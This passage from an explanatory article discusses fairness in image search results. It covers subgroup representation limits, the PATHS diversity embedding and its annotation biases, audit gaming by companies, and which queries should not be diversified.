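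A page may also have too few images to represent every subgroup. With *n* yes-or-no attributes there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> subgroups, so six attributes give 64, more than a page of 50 can show. On a phone screen with nine images, even four attributes are too many. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how proportional any page can be. Even a single small subgroup can be impossible to show proportionally. If nonwhite women should be 7.5% of the results, as in the House example, their share of a nine-image screen is about 0.7 images.

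A partial answer is to apply fine-grained targets over many pages. Twenty pages of 50 images have room for about 16 people from each of 64 subgroups. The average can look balanced even when some pages leave out whole groups, so it makes sense to keep a target for gender and skin tone on every page and apply targets for other attributes across the full set of pages.

Age is a strong candidate for a third attribute. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) analyzed 1.4 million online images and videos and found that women appear younger than men, especially in high-status occupations. A page with four equal subgroups could still consist of young women and older men.

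### Learning diversity from human judgements

Every list of attributes leaves something out, such as disability, religious dress or body shape. In *Generalized People Diversity*, Srinivasan, Schumann and colleagues (2024) argue that a short list also builds in its designers' views about which differences matter. They developed PATHS, an embedding that places images of similar-looking people close together whatever the setting. For example, an image of Isaac Newton under an apple tree should be near one of Gottfried Leibniz at a desk, and further from one of the mathematician Katherine Johnson at a desk.

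PATHS starts from CoCa, an image-text model whose embeddings have 1,408 numbers, and changes them in three steps:

1. The researchers combined 100 nouns, such as "doctor", with adjectives, such as "Buddhist". They found the directions in which the embeddings of these phrases vary most for the same noun and kept only those, which reduced each embedding to 12 numbers.
2. They added locations to the phrases ("bride at the beach"), found the directions that reflect the background, and removed them.
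3. Annotators looked at 30,000 sets of three images and picked the person who differed most from the other two. The researchers then adjusted the 12 numbers so that distances matched these choices more closely.

To build a page, MMR picks nine of 100 candidate images, using PATHS to measure how different they are. Annotators then judged whether the nine were more or less diverse than the nine most relevant images. The score is the percentage of pages they rated more diverse minus the percentage they rated less diverse:

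| Representation | 2019 occupation images | Diverse People Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| PATHS | +57.4 | +53.6 |
| Skin tone and gender only | +31.1 | +42.1 |
| Unmodified CoCa | −30.6 | +55.6 |

Srinivasan and colleagues built the Diverse People Dataset with more varied people and fewer distracting backgrounds. Unmodified CoCa does well on it because nearly any visual difference is a difference between people. On the occupation images, many of which show drawings or tiny figures, CoCa picks varied scenes and the people become less diverse. Celis and Keswani's MMR results showed the same weakness.

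These scores are overall impressions, so they don't show whether PATHS found more darker-skinned women, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. In each of 100 sets of three images, one person differed from the other two in skin tone and another differed in gender. Annotators picked the person of a different gender 81 times and the person with a different skin tone 11 times. In two further sets, a hijab also outweighed skin tone in seven of eight votes. A system that learns from such judgements could treat a page as diverse because the people on it vary in gender and dress, even if nearly all of them are lighter-skinned.

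PATHS also relies partly on lists. Eighteen experts chose the attributes behind its adjectives, giving priority to gender expression, body type, disability, nationality, age, religion and sexual orientation. Skin tone and race are not among those priorities, although nationality overlaps with them. Only eight people, from Brazil, India, Ghana and the Philippines, judged the final pages, and Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that such a small group can't represent the world's views. PATHS looks most useful as an addition to a joint count, because it can bring up results, such as a bride in a wheelchair, that gender and skin-tone targets don't cover.

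### Good scores that users don't see

A company can meet a target on the queries auditors are known to check but miss it on similar ones. After the 2015 study, Google claimed to have fixed the shortage of women in its occupation results. University of Washington researchers later found that the mix of men and women for "CEO" matched current statistics, but that fewer women appeared for "CEO United States". Audits can guard against this by varying the wording and keeping some queries private.

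User complaints are not a reliable check. Otterbacher, Checco and colleagues found in *Investigating User Perception of Gender Bias in Image Search* (2018) that people who were more sexist were less likely to notice gender bias in image results.

### When a query shouldn't be diversified

Most image searches need no target proportions. Of the 54,070 different queries that Gleason and colleagues collected, 1,481 (about 3%) passed their filters as safe, open-ended searches for people. They excluded searches for named people, such as "Taylor Swift", because the name determines who should appear.

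They also exclude queries that specify a group. People often add the group after a first search, going from "fall outfits" to "fall outfits for women" and then to "fall outfits for black women". Diversifying the results for that last query would ignore what the person asked for. Black participants used the word "Black" in about one in ten of their searches for people, compared with about one in a hundred for everyone else. This suggests the default results often didn't show people who looked like them, which supports showing a better mix for the original query.

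Some queries specify one attribute but not the other. For "bride", Srinivasan and colleagues found that a method designed to vary both skin tone and gender returned pictures with more men in them, including one of a Black bride surrounded by her wedding party. A more sensible target would be to vary skin tone among the brides and leave gender alone.

For a historical group, the target is the group's actual makeup. The six programmers of ENIAC were women, so adding men for balance would make the results wrong. A search for "programmer" has no such fixed answer. Someone searching for "House of representatives person", the query Rohrbach and colleagues used, may want to see the current members or get a general idea of who serves in the House. The membership figures suit the first reading, but there is a reasonable case for equal shares in the second.
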